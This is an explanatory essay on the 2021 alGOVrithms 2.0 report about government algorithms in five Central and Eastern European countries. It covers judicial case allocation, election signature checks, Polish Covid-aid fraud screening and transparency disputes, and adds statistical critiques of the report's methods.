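# alGOVrithms 2.0: Krzysztof Izdebski and the 2021 report on government algorithms in Central and Eastern Europe

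## What the 2021 report is and how it looked for government algorithms

Automated decision-making (ADM) is the use of software to make official decisions or prepare them for a human official. Examples include a program that picks which tax returns to inspect and a speed camera that feeds cases into a police computer. *alGOVrithms 2.0* (Škop, Vincze and colleagues, 2021) surveyed how public authorities in Czechia, Hungary, Kosovo, North Macedonia and Poland use such software. It came out in March 2021, between a first edition in 2019 and a third in 2023.

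Five non-governmental organisations did the research, each in its own country: KohoVolit.eu in Czechia, K-Monitor in Hungary, Open Data Kosovo, the Metamorphosis Foundation in North Macedonia and the ePaństwo Foundation in Poland. Krzysztof Izdebski of ePaństwo wrote the Polish part and edited the report with Art Alishani of Open Data Kosovo. The governments of Czechia, Hungary, Poland and Slovakia provided part of the funding through the International Visegrad Fund, so the survey covered agencies of three governments that helped pay for it. On the project page, *AlGOVrithms 2.0* (2020), Open Data Kosovo had promised a focus on how authorities buy ADM, but procurement is one of several topics in the finished report.

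Izdebski is a lawyer who specialises in access to public information and was ePaństwo's policy director in 2019, according to the speaker list of the Council of Europe's *World Forum for Democracy 2019* (2019). His work at a Polish centre on access to information dates back to 2007, according to POINT's conference biography, *Krzysztof Izdebski*. By the third edition he had moved to INPRIS, a Polish institute for law and society. The survey relied mainly on formal requests for documents held by public bodies, which fits his background.

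### Why kindergartens came into it

Izdebski explained why the subject mattered in a 2019 article for Apolitical, an online platform for public servants. He asked whether people who distrust their governments are also right to distrust the tools those governments give them, and he thought they already had quite a few reasons to. His example was the software that the city of Wrocław used to run kindergarten admissions. (In the English text, the software recruits kindergarten "staff". This looks like a mistranslation, because the city's login guide, *Logowanie do systemu elektronicznej rekrutacji* (2019), is addressed to candidates who are starting kindergarten or school.) One parent told a local news station that families had to organise on social networks, compare results and collect errors themselves, then report them to officials who could not explain anything.

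Izdebski argued that the city lacked a policy for explaining and correcting the tool, and that this undermined trust in both the tool and the authority. He did not claim that the software had ranked any child wrongly, which a single complaint could not show. He added that officials often know no more than the parents do about how their software works. For example, the abstract of the first edition, Škop and colleagues' *alGOVrithms*, reports that some offices told the researchers they used computers, so surely some algorithms were involved.

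In 2021 Škop and colleagues used a much graver case. The Dutch government had resigned that January over a scandal in which, across nine years, officials falsely accused more than 26,000 families of childcare-benefit fraud. They attribute the resignation to "excessive faith in governing through algorithms", then concede a few lines later that nobody had explicitly blamed algorithms. They conclude that secrecy and ignorance about algorithms can lead to discrimination when combined with an organisational culture that ignores individual needs. That is plausible, but the survey does not test it, because none of its main questions is about how results differ between groups of citizens.

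### What counts as an alGOVrithm

The project coined the word "alGOVrithm" and in 2021 defined it as "automated selection or filtering processes" that authorities use in decision-making and whose output directly or indirectly affects citizens' well-being. The definition does not require machine learning, so it includes a rule-based system, which follows rules people have written and does not learn from data, if an authority uses it to sort people, cases or payments.

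Škop and colleagues observed that governments were writing strategies for artificial intelligence while paying little attention to simpler programs that already affected people's rights and obligations. Poland's AI policy of January 2021, for example, covers only AI.

The definition is broad enough that the survey includes tools that decide nothing about anyone. One is Busulla.com, a careers-advice site that a private firm owns and Kosovo's schools subscribe to. Another is a Hungarian careers questionnaire whose individual results only the pupil can see, and which the report concedes is not yet suitable for automated decisions. *alGOVrithms 3.0* (Škop, Vincze and colleagues, 2023) reworded the definition so that the output must influence citizens directly, though the software's part in the decision may be indirect. It also dropped the words about selection and filtering. These changes did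 not narrow the scope in practice, since the 2023 report still includes Busulla.com, alongside a system for saving electricity in Polish schools.

### Which countries, and what had changed

The countries covered changed with every edition. Research for the first edition ran from November 2018 to April 2019, according to *alGOVrithms*, a page by CRTA, the Serbian partner.

| Country | 2019 | 2021 | 2023 | Systems listed in 2021 |
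|---|---|---|---|---|
| Czechia | yes | yes | yes | 2 |
| Hungary | yes | yes | yes | 9 |
| Poland | yes | yes | yes | 4 |
| Georgia | yes | no | no | – |
| Serbia | yes | no | no | – |
| Slovakia | yes | no | no | – |
| Kosovo | no | yes | yes | 4 |
| North Macedonia | no | yes | no | 4 |

The 2021 research was the first extended work on the topic in Kosovo and North Macedonia, and there were no earlier findings to update. Any claim about change over time can therefore only draw on evidence from Czechia, Hungary and Poland.

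The report found little change in Czechia. The country still had no comprehensive law on government algorithms and no central body to coordinate or oversee them. The pandemic had moved officials' meetings online but had hardly affected automated decisions. Czech agencies were also reluctant to give out information, so some changes may have gone unreported.

In Hungary, by contrast, administrative IT had boomed since the first edition, according to Orsolya Vincze of K-Monitor, who covered the country for Škop and colleagues. A 2016 act had allowed decisions without human intervention in the simplest matters. By 2021 only a few types of case were decided this way, but in a growing number of others a human supervised only the final step. An EU-financed project that began in December 2020 planned ten pilots of automated administrative decisions. In its AI strategy, also from 2020, the government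 aimed to digitise 60% of government administration by 2030 and promised an ethics board that would write a code. By the third edition, Škop and colleagues still had not heard of any such rules. They had also seen no spike in new ADM across their four countries, which suggests that the Hungarian boom either slowed or continued without their noticing.

### Three ways of asking

The partners adapted the 2019 method at an online workshop in October 2020. They read what was already public, sent freedom of information requests and interviewed experts and officials. They often held interviews before sending the requests, partly to find out how much the officials knew. Where the pandemic delayed a formal answer, researchers gathered the information informally. At least one refusal, over Polish Covid aid, went to court.

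For each system Škop and colleagues worked through six topics:

1. Do authorities use algorithms in their software, and in which sectors?
2. How does the algorithm work?
3. Does a law regulate it, or only an internal document, or nothing?
4. Who created it? If a company did, on what legal basis, and did the tender notice mention transparency?
5. Can the public see it, as open source or through a freedom of information request?
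6. Who checks its accuracy and fairness, and can people appeal against its output?

These are sensible questions. An agency that answered all six would give a citizen most of what they need to contest a result. But the method depends on the agency recognising its own software in the question, and on the researcher knowing which agency to ask.

Each researcher chose independently where to send requests and whom to interview, so the counts in the table above can't be used to rank countries. The table lists nine Hungarian systems and two Czech ones. The difference may reflect more automation in Hungary, a Hungarian researcher who wrote to more offices, or Hungarian offices that replied more often.

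The entries also differ in scope. Hungary's tax authority has a single entry, although it named at least three uses of its algorithms, including checking tax and customs declarations and screening online invoices. Czechia's single entry for "quality control" covers areas as different as food processing, the nuclear industry and presidential elections. The survey describes 22 of the 23 systems on the list and only names the other, a ranking of projects for the Hungarian Scientific Research Fund.

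The 2021 list also has gaps. *alGOVrithms* (2019), a web summary of the first edition by its Georgian partner, IDFI, covers Poland's software for assigning judges to cases and STIR, a system Poland introduced against tax fraud. Neither is on the 2021 list for Poland, and the court software returned in 2023. The list also omits Prague's parking control, although the Czech chapter names parking control among the country's biggest systems.

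Even so, Škop and colleagues assume in their conclusions that differences in the number of cases between countries partly reflect how digitised each country is. Their data don't support this, since by the same logic Kosovo would be more digitised than Czechia. The list is better read as a set of cases that five people managed to find. A separate survey can give a different picture of the same country. AlgorithmWatch's *Automating Society Report 2020* reported no major developments in Poland's use of ADM in 2019, the year officials in the town of Świdnik first ran a program to find residents missing from waste-fee declarations.

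### Four replies

The weaknesses of the method are easiest to see in what the authorities wrote back.

Hungary's police run a chain of three systems. Véda, a network of 365 fixed and 160 mobile cameras set up between 2012 and 2015 under an EU programme, records a vehicle's registration number and speed with the place and time. KAFIR checks this record against the traffic registry, for instance to see whether the vehicle is stolen, and uploads everything to Robotzsaru ("Robocop"), the main police software. The resulting files then go to the responsible authority. No human can intervene before that point, and an administrator checks the case only afterwards. Liability does not depend on fault. Car websites have reported fines for physically impossible violations, and most of the drivers fined paid without further complaint.

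This is about the closest the survey comes to an automatic fine. But when Vincze sent a freedom of information request, the police read it as covering only fully automatic decisions. They answered that automation merely supported their system, so it fell outside the research. Procurement documents and contract excerpts were available but contained little about auditing or what happens when the system makes a mistake, so the police's narrow reading left the questions that mattered most to a wrongly fined driver largely unanswered.

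The National Media and Communication Authority said it did not use automatic decision-making systems. It does operate IRIS, a system its own staff built between about 2010 and 2013. IRIS records and pre-processes broadcasts so that the authority can identify possible violations, and it holds data on more than 8 million programmes from 141 radio and television channels. Procurement papers described plans to replace much of the human work with automatic age ratings, advertising measurement and tracking of public figures on air. The tracking would use face recognition and a database of faces. The authority withdrew the preliminary procurement notice in December 2020.

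The denial was not necessarily false. If IRIS only collects recordings and flags material, and a person decides whether a broadcaster broke the rules, the authority can truthfully say that no machine decides. But that answers a narrower question than the one the researchers cared about. The 2021 definition also covers filtering that feeds into a decision, and the survey describes IRIS as doing that.

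In the case of the Directorate General for Audit of European Funds, which checks EU-funded grants in Hungary after payment, the researchers were the ones who were mistaken. They assumed that an office with so much financial data would use software to flag suspicious projects. The office replied in detail that in most cases it used monetary unit sampling, a random method set out in EU guidance, with no pre-screening. The sampling unit is a single unit of currency, so larger payments are more likely to be selected. If total spending is *V* and the auditor draws *n* units, a payment of size *v* enters the sample with a probability of about *nv/V*. With €100 million in spending and 50 draws, a €1 million payment has roughly an even chance of selection, and any payment of €2 million or more is certain to be selected. The recipient's record does not affect these chances. The entry stayed on the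 list, which is defensible because random sampling is still automated selection, but it is listed under fraud detection, which is misleading.

Gdynia, on the Polish coast, is the least clear of the four cases. Media reports said that the city used self-learning algorithms to detect groups of people and check whether residents obeyed the pandemic ban on assembly. The Polish company Toolpoox had built a crowd detector during a hackathon, and the city's own portal stated that 18 of its 138 surveillance cameras were detecting gatherings. In reply to a formal request, the city said that it did not use the Visual Crowd Detector application, and that this was the domain of its Bosch cameras, "which have built-in video analytics". Škop and colleagues concluded that the system had apparently never gone into use. That may be right about Toolpoox's product, but it leaves open whether the Bosch cameras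 were doing the same job, and the mention of built-in analytics suggests that they could. A request about what the cameras detect, regardless of the software used, would have been harder to evade.

Some authorities, including North Macedonia's interior ministry, did not answer. The survey's section on the ministry's street cameras in Skopje is based on public announcements and headed "Mass Biometric Surveillance". In the same section, the researchers ask what exactly the cameras record and who has access to biometric data, so the heading goes beyond what they knew.

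The method worked well for Hungary's careers questionnaire, which the law required all eighth-graders to complete in 2020. News reports had said that it was steering 14-year-olds towards vocational training. The Education Office released the table of parameters behind the questionnaire, so the researchers could check this themselves instead of relying on general answers about fairness. They found hardly any systematic bias and attributed the skewed results to the simplicity of the algorithm.

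### Article 22 and the human in the chain

European law also distinguishes between software that decides and software that helps, as the Hungarian police did. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, has applied since May 2018. Its Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that software makes entirely on its own, if those decisions have legal effects for them or affect them in a similarly serious way. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, describes this as a general ban with listed exceptions, such as when the person explicitly consents or a contract requires the decision. The most important exception for public authorities is that national law may authorise such decisions if it also provides safeguards.

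The exceptions in Article 22 probably don't matter for most of the systems in the survey. According to the first edition's findings, as IDFI published them, Article 22 seemed irrelevant in most cases because a "human factor" was involved or the algorithm had no direct impact on a citizen's situation. The first edition applied this reasoning even to speed cameras, because in Prague a member of the municipal police was supposed to review every decision.

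The authors hedged that view, which counts a human's presence regardless of what the person does. An officer who approves a long queue of photographs without looking would count as a human factor just as much as one who studies each photograph, though only the second protects the driver. If the view is right, an authority can avoid the main European safeguard by adding a person at the end of the process. It can then tell a researcher, as the Hungarian police did, that the system is not really automatic.

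The clearest candidate for Article 22 in the 2021 survey is Hungary's processing of maternity-benefit claims. Since a 2017 amendment, a government decree has required the State Treasury to use automated decision-making for claims submitted electronically. Outside the EU, North Macedonia adopted the same general rule as Article 22 in its data protection law of February 2020. The country's researchers thought the legal provisions could be called sufficient for the few systems then in use, but warned that the lack of a systematic approach left room for misuse.

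The European Commission has since proposed loosening the wording of Article 22 in the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the change would move the article away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. EDRi later reported in *The Digital Omnibus* that a draft compromise among the member states no longer contained the proposal.

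## Systems meant to be random: allocating court cases and checking election signatures

Courts adopt case-allocation systems, which assign cases to judges at random, to stop court presidents from choosing the judge. A president who can choose could send a politician's trial to a friendly judge. These systems are meant to protect citizens from human interference, whereas with speed cameras and benefit claims, a human is there to protect citizens from the software. But nobody can tell from one result whether a draw was rigged, because a fair draw also produces a single name.

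### North Macedonia: going around the draw

North Macedonia introduced its Automated Court Case Management Information System (ACCMIS) in all 34 courts in 2010 to replace distributing cases by hand. The database is at the Supreme Court. Members of the Judicial Council and the presidents of the basic courts can view it but, according to Škop and colleagues, cannot intervene or change anything.

Suspicion grew when cases that a Special Prosecutor's Office had brought against high officials went to judges with close ties to VMRO-DPMNE, then the ruling party. After a change of government, the Ministry of Justice inspected the Skopje Criminal Court, the Court of Appeals and the Supreme Court. It found that the presidents of all three courts had been assigning cases by hand instead of using ACCMIS. Prosecutors charged only the former president of the Criminal Court, over about 50 cases. He was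 sentenced to three and a half years in prison and, as of March 2021, was the only person sentenced for abusing the system.

The presidents bypassed the program, and the inspectors did not report that anyone had altered it. An outsider could therefore have read all of its source code and found nothing wrong. Comparing the cases each court registered with the draws ACCMIS made would have been far more useful.

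Škop and colleagues contradict themselves about what happened next. They write that the scandal led to the suspension of ACCMIS, "even to this day", but also report that the then justice minister, Renata Deskoska, said in 2019 that checks in seven courts had found it distributing cases automatically. The minister's account fits the other evidence better. In 2020 the European Commission called for improvements to make ACCMIS "fully functional and reliable", which suggests the system was working poorly but still in use.

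More recent evidence also suggests that ACCMIS was very probably in use at the end of 2025. In December 2025 a committee of the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe (2025) unanimously adopted a draft resolution that welcomes the introduction of ACCMIS. This is odd wording for a fifteen-year-old system, but the committee would have been even less likely to use it for a suspended one. The committee was also concerned about outdated court infrastructure and low perceived judicial independence. The European Commission's 2025 rule-of-law chapter on North Macedonia describes continuing work on digital case management, with challenges remaining. Neither institution's statement establishes that cases are now assigned to judges at random.

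### Kosovo: audited, but for what?

The Kosovo Judicial Council began developing its case management system, SMIL, in 2013 with money from foreign donors. When a court registers a case, SMIL looks for available judges in the right department and assigns one using what Škop and colleagues call "equal probability principles". It is also supposed to give judges equal workloads.

These two aims conflict. Suppose a court has ten judges and 100 cases, and each judge is equally likely to get each case. Judges would get ten cases on average, with a standard deviation of three, so the busiest would typically get about 15 and the least busy about five. To even this out, the software has to favour judges with fewer cases, which makes the chances unequal. Škop and colleagues don't explain how SMIL deals with this, and only the relevant authorities can see its code.

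(Kosovo's customs service has a similar problem and does without a lottery. Its software gives each incoming case to an officer according to workload. Most cases are finished within hours, so the workloads keep shifting and traders can't easily predict which officer they will get.)

The presiding judge can reassign a case in SMIL in exceptional circumstances, but has to justify it. The judge can also replace a disputed assignment without examining how the software made it. That may help the person who complained, but a faulty program would keep making the same mistake. The 2021 researchers found no disputed assignments and concluded that people took the algorithm's functioning for granted.

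Kosovo's system looked much better two years later. In the third edition, Škop and colleagues examine case allocation in Hungary, Kosovo and Poland, and describe Kosovo as the only one of the three with "systemic and independent control". Audits take place every year, and the Norwegian Judicial Administration receives progress reports and monitors the project.

It is unclear whether this control covers the draw. The third edition does not identify the auditors or say what they test, and an annual audit of a donor project could easily be about spending, security or delivery. Norway's foreign ministry also helps to finance SMIL, so the Norwegian monitors are independent of Kosovo's courts but not of the project's funders. Both editions could be right if SMIL is audited regularly but nobody has tested its draw.

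SMIL has become more open in other ways. People can now follow their own cases online, and a public platform publishes statistics on the work of courts and judges. If those statistics included every assignment and the judges eligible at the time, outsiders could run the test themselves.

In Hungary, by contrast, the heads of more than one hundred courts still allocated cases under general instructions in 2023. Only the Metropolitan Court of Budapest was known to use an algorithm, and only for some of its cases. The government had promised automatic allocation at the Curia, the country's highest court, to meet EU funding conditions. Human rights organisations wanted it in the lower courts too.

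### Poland: the fight over the algorithm

Poland's Random Case Allocation System (SLPS in Polish) assigns cases in the ordinary courts. Izdebski's foundation, ePaństwo, took the Ministry of Justice to court to find out how the system works.

The ministry had refused to disclose the algorithm. ePaństwo argued that it was public information and invoked the right to a fair trial, since the software determines who judges a case. According to Digital Freedom Fund's *ePaństwo Foundation v. Ministry of Justice of Poland* (2022), a regional administrative court in Warsaw dismissed the claim in September 2018, and the foundation appealed.

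On 19 April 2021, a month after *alGOVrithms 2.0* came out, the Supreme Administrative Court ruled that the algorithm was public information. It reasoned that the algorithm is a sequence of steps leading to the appointment of a particular judge. The public could ask what those steps were if officials carried them out on paper, and using a computer does not change that. The court said the information was technical "due solely to technological progress".

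By then, almost four years had passed since the first attempts to get access, according to *Random Case Allocation System Algorithm as Public Information*, a commentary from DELab at the University of Warsaw. It adds that the ruling left the limits of the right unclear. An approving legal note, *Algorytm służący automatyzacji wyznaczania składów orzekających w sądach powszechnych jako informacja publiczna*, interprets the ruling as covering algorithms closely tied to how a public authority functions. That would include the allocation of judges, but perhaps not every program a ministry runs.

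The ministry complied and published a description. The version set out in Informatyk Zakładowy's *Algorytm losowania utworzony na podstawie dokumentacji analitycznej* (2021) works roughly like this:

1. The software lists the active judges in the department who hear that category of case.
2. It works out what assigning the case would "cost" each judge, a measure that takes workload into account.
3. It puts the judges with the lowest cost into a pool, whose size is set for that draw.
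4. A hardware random number generator picks one judge from the pool.
5. The software adds the cost of the case to that judge's load and then adjusts the figures, so that they express differences between judges instead of running totals.

The system therefore chooses at random only among the less busy judges. If a department had 12 judges and a pool of four, eight judges would have no chance of getting the next case, and anyone who knew the loads and the pool size could name the four who did. A smaller pool spreads the work more evenly but makes the draw easier to predict. The same conflict exists in Kosovo, but here the public can see how the system's designers handled it.

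A description only shows outsiders what the program is supposed to do. In a later case, the Supreme Administrative Court held that the ministry should release the source code as well, but the ministry had not done so by March 2023.

The ministry doesn't seem to have published the source code since. In March 2025 Mazur (2025), an undersecretary of state at the ministry, answered a parliamentary question about the system's transparency. He listed the published algorithm, a search tool that finds the report of a draw by case number, and bulk reports available since October 2024, but not the source code. In a second reply that November, Mazur (2025) wrote that the ministry had commissioned a security audit, including a review of the source code, which would end on 10 January 2026. He did not mention publication. A security audit mainly looks for ways to break into a system, and letting a contractor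 read the code doesn't give the public the access that the court ordered. The ministry did keep the description up to date, and its *Dokumentacja analytyczna* (Polish Ministry of Justice, 2025) covers version 1.18.

### What the Polish records have been good for

The reports of individual draws may matter more than the source code. Each report lists the judges in the draw and their weights, and the court attaches it to the case file so that the parties can challenge an irregular result. A Polish administrative court has held that these reports and the parameters behind them are, in principle, public information.

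In February 2025, a member of parliament asked why only one judge had taken part in the draw for a case about the Justice Fund. The Warsaw Regional Court had already denied this three days after the draw and published the system's report on it. All the court's first-instance judges had taken part except those who were not receiving new cases or were excluded from that category. According to Mazur, the system had produced a second report, for the lay judges, and people had probably confused the two. Publishing the report dealt with the rumour quickly, but ruling out abuse completely would also require knowing who had excluded the missing judges, when and why.

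In 2020 Poland's Supreme Audit Office found that missing functions had prevented the system from ensuring random and even allocation. Škop and colleagues assumed in 2023 that the ministry had fixed the errors, because they knew of no problems reported in the previous two years. The lack of reports was weak evidence, since most people affected by a faulty random allocation have no way of noticing the fault.

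Mazur later listed nine faults found since December 2023 and called none of them critical. Most had no effect on which judge got a case, but one made the software leave out absent judges when it redistributed a judge's caseload, contrary to the court rules. Mazur wrote that the repair took a month, but the dates he gave run from June 2024 to July 2025. He probably meant July 2024, because a newer version of the software existed by June 2025. Another fault let an operator reduce a panel of three judges to one through a particular sequence of steps. The contractor found it during testing, and the ministry knew of no court where it had happened.

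The government has since reduced the role of the draw. According to the Polish Ministry of Justice, the system still draws the reporting judge in three-judge cases, but the court president can have the other two assigned by open rules, such as going down an alphabetical list in the order cases arrive. The title of Brussels Signal's *Polish government ends random selection of judges for court cases* (2025) therefore overstates the change. The ministry says the new rules have sped up cases in large courts and that a year later there were practically no complaints.

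Still, the change is bigger than the ministry suggests. Two judges can outvote the third, and anyone can read the list and predict the next names. A litigant who can time a filing, or a clerk who controls the order of registration, might be able to influence which judges hear a case.

### Czechia: drawing sheets instead of signatures

The Czech Interior Ministry uses random selection to check petitions. A presidential candidate needs the support of 20 deputies or 10 senators, or else 50,000 signatures from eligible voters. The ministry checks two random batches of 8,500 signatures and uses the results to judge the whole petition. In the 2013 election, it excluded three candidates this way, according to Škop and colleagues. One of the candidates successfully challenged her exclusion in court.

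Škop and colleagues cite unnamed independent research that concluded the selection was not random. The ministry had drawn sheets of signatures at random and then checked every signature on them. A court accepted the procedure as good enough, so the candidate who won presumably did so on other grounds, which Škop and colleagues do not give.

If every sheet had the same chance of selection, then so did every signature, and the method would not systematically help or hurt anyone, so calling it "not random" goes too far. Statisticians call this cluster sampling. Its weakness is that signatures on the same sheet tend to resemble each other, because one volunteer may have collected them all on one street corner, or one person may have made them all up. After nineteen signatures on a bad sheet have been checked, checking the twentieth therefore adds little information.

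Sampling whole sheets instead of individual signatures multiplies the variance of the estimated error rate by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of signatures per sheet and *ρ* is the correlation between signatures on the same sheet. This factor is called the design effect. With invented figures of 20 signatures per sheet and a correlation of 0.1, it is 1 + 19 × 0.1 = 2.9, so 8,500 signatures sampled by the sheet provide about as much information as 2,900 sampled individually.

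This can matter a lot for a candidate close to the threshold. A candidate with 56,000 signatures, 10% of them invalid, would have 50,400 valid ones and should qualify, but would appear to fall short if more than about 10.7% of the signatures in a batch were invalid. If the ministry drew 8,500 signatures individually, the standard error would be about 0.33 percentage points and the chance of wrongly failing the candidate about 1 in 70. If it drew whole sheets, the standard error would be about 0.55 points and the chance about 1 in 10. These estimates treat one batch as decisive and ignore the small gain in precision from sampling a sizeable share of the petition. Sampling error could also let through a candidate who should have failed.

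Škop and colleagues write that the procedure "most likely" affected who could run. Whether it did depends on how close the excluded candidates were to 50,000 valid signatures, and they give neither the totals nor the error rates. It is easier to show that the procedure was flawed. The ministry could have numbered the signatures and drawn numbers at random, without having to check any more signatures.

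### How an outsider could test a draw

The Czech flaw was in the rules of the draw, so it could be found without the program's code. The rules also determine what a fair result looks like. Poland's software deliberately evens out the workload, so even a rigged system could pass a test of whether every judge gets the same number of cases. A better test would check where the chosen judge stood in the pool each time. In 2,000 hypothetical draws from a pool of four, with each position equally likely, each position should be chosen about 500 times, with a standard deviation of about 19. If one position were chosen 600 times, something would be wrong with the draw.

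This requires a log of every draw, listing the judges in the pool, those left out and why. Poland's bulk reports provide some of this information. The log should also keep cancelled and repeated draws, because an official could redraw until a preferred judge comes up, without tampering with the generator. Random allocation also needs enough judges in the pool. The Human Rights Education and Monitoring Center's *Case allocation system in Georgia* concluded that some courts had too few judges for random distribution to work at all.

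A small number of rigged cases can go unnoticed even in a complete log. If someone steered 50 of those 2,000 cases to a friendly judge whose position in the pool kept changing, the totals would look normal. A tester would do better to focus on the cases that someone had a reason to steer. For example, if five of 20 eligible judges are close to a party, and six trials of that party's politicians all go to those five, the probability under an equal draw is (1/4)⁶, or about 1 in 4,000. The tester has to decide which trials and judges count before looking at the results, because almost any set of draws contains some striking pattern. For Skopje, Škop and colleagues report the suspicious assignments but not the number of cases or eligible judges, so readers can't do this calculation.

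None of these tests would catch a court president who never runs the draw. To detect this, an outsider needs the court's full register of cases and a record of every manual assignment, including who made it and why. Every registered case should then match either a draw or a recorded manual assignment.

The source code shows only whether the program follows its published rules. It can reveal a hidden exception for certain judges or a mistake in calculating workloads. But Poland's hardware generator produces numbers that nobody can reproduce, so even someone with the code could not rerun an old draw unless the generator's number had been logged.

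## Systems that check on people: Covid aid, waste fees, quarantine and speeding

Random case allocation is a check on officials. In the third edition, however, Škop and colleagues wrote that most of the systems they had identified were meant to improve the state's control over citizens. A mistake by such a system can lead to a lost grant, a fine or an inspection, so it matters how often the system is wrong and whether people can find out why it picked them.

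### Covid aid: six questions, no answers

In spring 2020 the Polish government put the Polish Development Fund (PFR), a state-owned company, in charge of paying pandemic aid to businesses. PFR paid 74 billion zlotys to more than 350,000 firms, according to its own account, which Balczun (2025), the minister of state assets, passed on to parliament. Firms could apply only online, and the money arrived 48 hours later on average. Staff could not have checked applications by hand at that speed, so software compared what applicants said about their finances and employees with data from the tax administration and the Social Insurance Institution. It also assessed appeals.

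The anti-fraud check did more than match figures. According to Škop and colleagues, it looked for irregularities such as amounts that were too high for the number of employees, and it was also going to examine what firms spent the money on. It also assessed whether a firm's turnover had fallen because of the pandemic or for another reason, such as a failed investment. This is hard for software to determine, because tax records can show that a café lost half its revenue but not why. A program could compare the café with others in the same town and treat any extra loss as the owner's fault, but this would penalise a café whose customers had all worked in a neighbouring office block that was now empty. PFR told the press what the system checked but did not explain how it made those checks.

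Izdebski wrote in *Anti-fraud algorithm is silently controlling COVID-19 subsidies in Poland* that the authorities first asked a firm with an anomaly for a written explanation. If they found the explanation inadequate, PFR demanded the money back, and if the firm didn't pay, the case went to other authorities.

On 5 January 2021 his foundation, ePaństwo, put six questions to the Central Anticorruption Bureau (CBA), which had helped create the system:

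1. Who built the fraud-prevention algorithm?
2. Who was the main contractor?
3. If the contractor came from outside the agencies involved, which of them chose it, and by what procedure?
4. What did the contract say?
5. How much did the system cost?
6. Who checks that it works correctly, and how?

The CBA refused to answer any of the questions. It said the information was classified and that releasing it would hinder criminal investigations, the courts, and the protection of security and public order. Izdebski objected that the CBA should have considered each question separately, since disclosing the cost, for example, hardly seemed to affect its operations.

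He was right about the cost, and it is hard to see how naming whoever checks the system for errors would help a fraudster. The CBA had a better argument about the contract, which might have listed warning signs that fraudsters could avoid, but the CBA could have blacked out those parts. None of the six questions asked for the detection rules.

ePaństwo complained to the Regional Administrative Court in Warsaw and was waiting for a hearing date when the 2021 report came out. Web searches turn up no judgment in the case. The foundation's victory over the case-allocation algorithm that April would not necessarily have helped, because a secrecy exception can still apply to information that is public in principle. The CBA had also won a related dispute. In Polish Helsinki Foundation for Human Rights' *Sąd oddalił skargę dot. udostępnienia informacji o programie umożliwiającym monitorowanie komputerów*,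 the foundation reported that an administrative court had dismissed its complaint after the CBA refused to say whether it used a particular program for monitoring computers. That judgment was not final, and secrecy is easier to justify for a surveillance tool than for the price of a fraud check.

Polish law is stricter still about STIR, the system against tax fraud that the first edition covered. STIR assigns risk indicators to bank accounts, and the tax authorities can then have a bank block an account for 72 hours, or longer with an extension. Anyone who discloses STIR's algorithm without authorisation can go to prison for up to five years, according to *Poland* (Mileszyk and Tarkowski, 2020). When ePaństwo asked about an outside contractor for STIR, the finance ministry refused on different grounds, saying that the clearing house that runs the system is a private entity.

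### When PFR wanted the money back

PFR could refuse to pay a subsidy, or refuse to write one off later, if the CBA or the tax administration gave the firm a negative recommendation. It did not have to give the firm a reason or allow an appeal. The Supreme Audit Office (Najwyższa Izba Kontroli) criticised this arrangement in its 2023 audit of the ministry in charge, *Efekty wybranych działań państwa podejmowanych w celu łagodzenia skutków epidemii w gospodarce*, and concluded that the law did not entitle the minister to give PFR such a power. PFR replies that the office's separate audit of PFR found no irregularities in fraud prevention. Both findings could be right if PFR followed rules that were themselves flawed.

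Other firms had better remedies. They filed almost 25,000 queries about decisions on their applications, and PFR granted extra money to more than 11,000 beneficiaries after the normal deadline. PFR presents this as proof that its complaints procedure worked. The outcome also suggests that the automatic check often got the first answer wrong or used wrong data.

The secrecy did more harm once PFR began demanding repayment. In May 2024 PFR said it was reclaiming whole subsidies from about 1,000 firms on suspicion of abuse. The number of firms facing repayment demands later grew to several thousand, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Sąd po stronie przedsiębiorcy w sporze z PFR. Takich spraw są tysiące* (2025), which linked the demands to opinions from the CBA and the tax administration. Rada Przedsiębiorczości, a council of business organisations, expressed concern in *Stanowisko Rady Przedsiębiorczości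 w sprawie masowych pozwów PFR o zwrot subwencji* (2025) about mass lawsuits based on undisclosed CBA assessments. Lewandowski's *Dlaczego PFR domaga się zwrotu subwencji udzielonych przedsiębiorcom?* (2025) complained that PFR cites a "risk of abuse" found by the CBA without saying what the risk is. The courts issue payment orders, and firms have to defend themselves without knowing what they are suspected of doing.

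Firms have sued PFR over refused subsidies, and PFR lost only two of the 51 suits that had finished by October 2025. That record is weak evidence that the refusals were right, because few of the refused firms sued, and a firm that doesn't know why PFR refused it can hardly prove the reason wrong.

In September 2025 a Warsaw court dismissed PFR's claim for repayment against Arlen, which makes clothing for the army. This was a first-instance ruling on whether Arlen was small enough to qualify, so it doesn't settle whether PFR can rely on secret assessments. PFR argued that it had not verified applicants' statements before paying them, which is hard to reconcile with its account of an automatic check. Most likely, tax and insurance data could confirm a firm's revenue and headcount, but not its ownership links to other companies, which were at issue here.

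It is also unclear how much the software influenced the repayment demands. The CBA set up a team in May 2020 to vet the people and firms in the aid programmes, and its officers may or may not have used the algorithm to write their recommendations. PFR says that it relies entirely on the findings of specialised bodies. If that is true, PFR may not know why the CBA suspected a firm, and the CBA won't disclose its reasons.

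### Świdnik and Kosovo: a match and a risk score

The town of Świdnik used software to find people who lived there but were missing from waste-fee declarations. It got the tool through GovTech, a government programme in which public bodies set challenges and companies competed to solve them. RapidSoft won the challenge, and its prize was a contract without a further tender. The program compiled and compared records from the registry office, the social assistance centre, schools, kindergartens and nurseries. Officials first used it in 2019 and found more than 1,300 people who had not been in the system. Świdnik then decided to share the software with other towns in the region.

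The figure of 1,300 doesn't show how well the tool works, because it doesn't separate correct matches from wrong ones. Suppose a town has 40,000 residents, of whom 1,000 are undeclared. A program that catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else will produce 900 correct matches and 390 wrong ones. The town could announce that it had found almost 1,300 people, although about 30% of them had done nothing wrong. A perfect program in a town with 1,290 undeclared residents would give the same total.

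A match could be wrong if a child attends a school in Świdnik but lives in a village outside it, or if a family has moved away since its last contact with the social assistance centre. To show the error rate, the town would need to report how many people it contacted and how many of them owed nothing.

The choice of records also affects who gets caught. Families with a child in nursery and people who receive social assistance are easy to find, while an undeclared lodger with no children and no benefits may not appear in any of these records. Even if the tool matched every record correctly, it could still collect mostly from parents and poorer residents.

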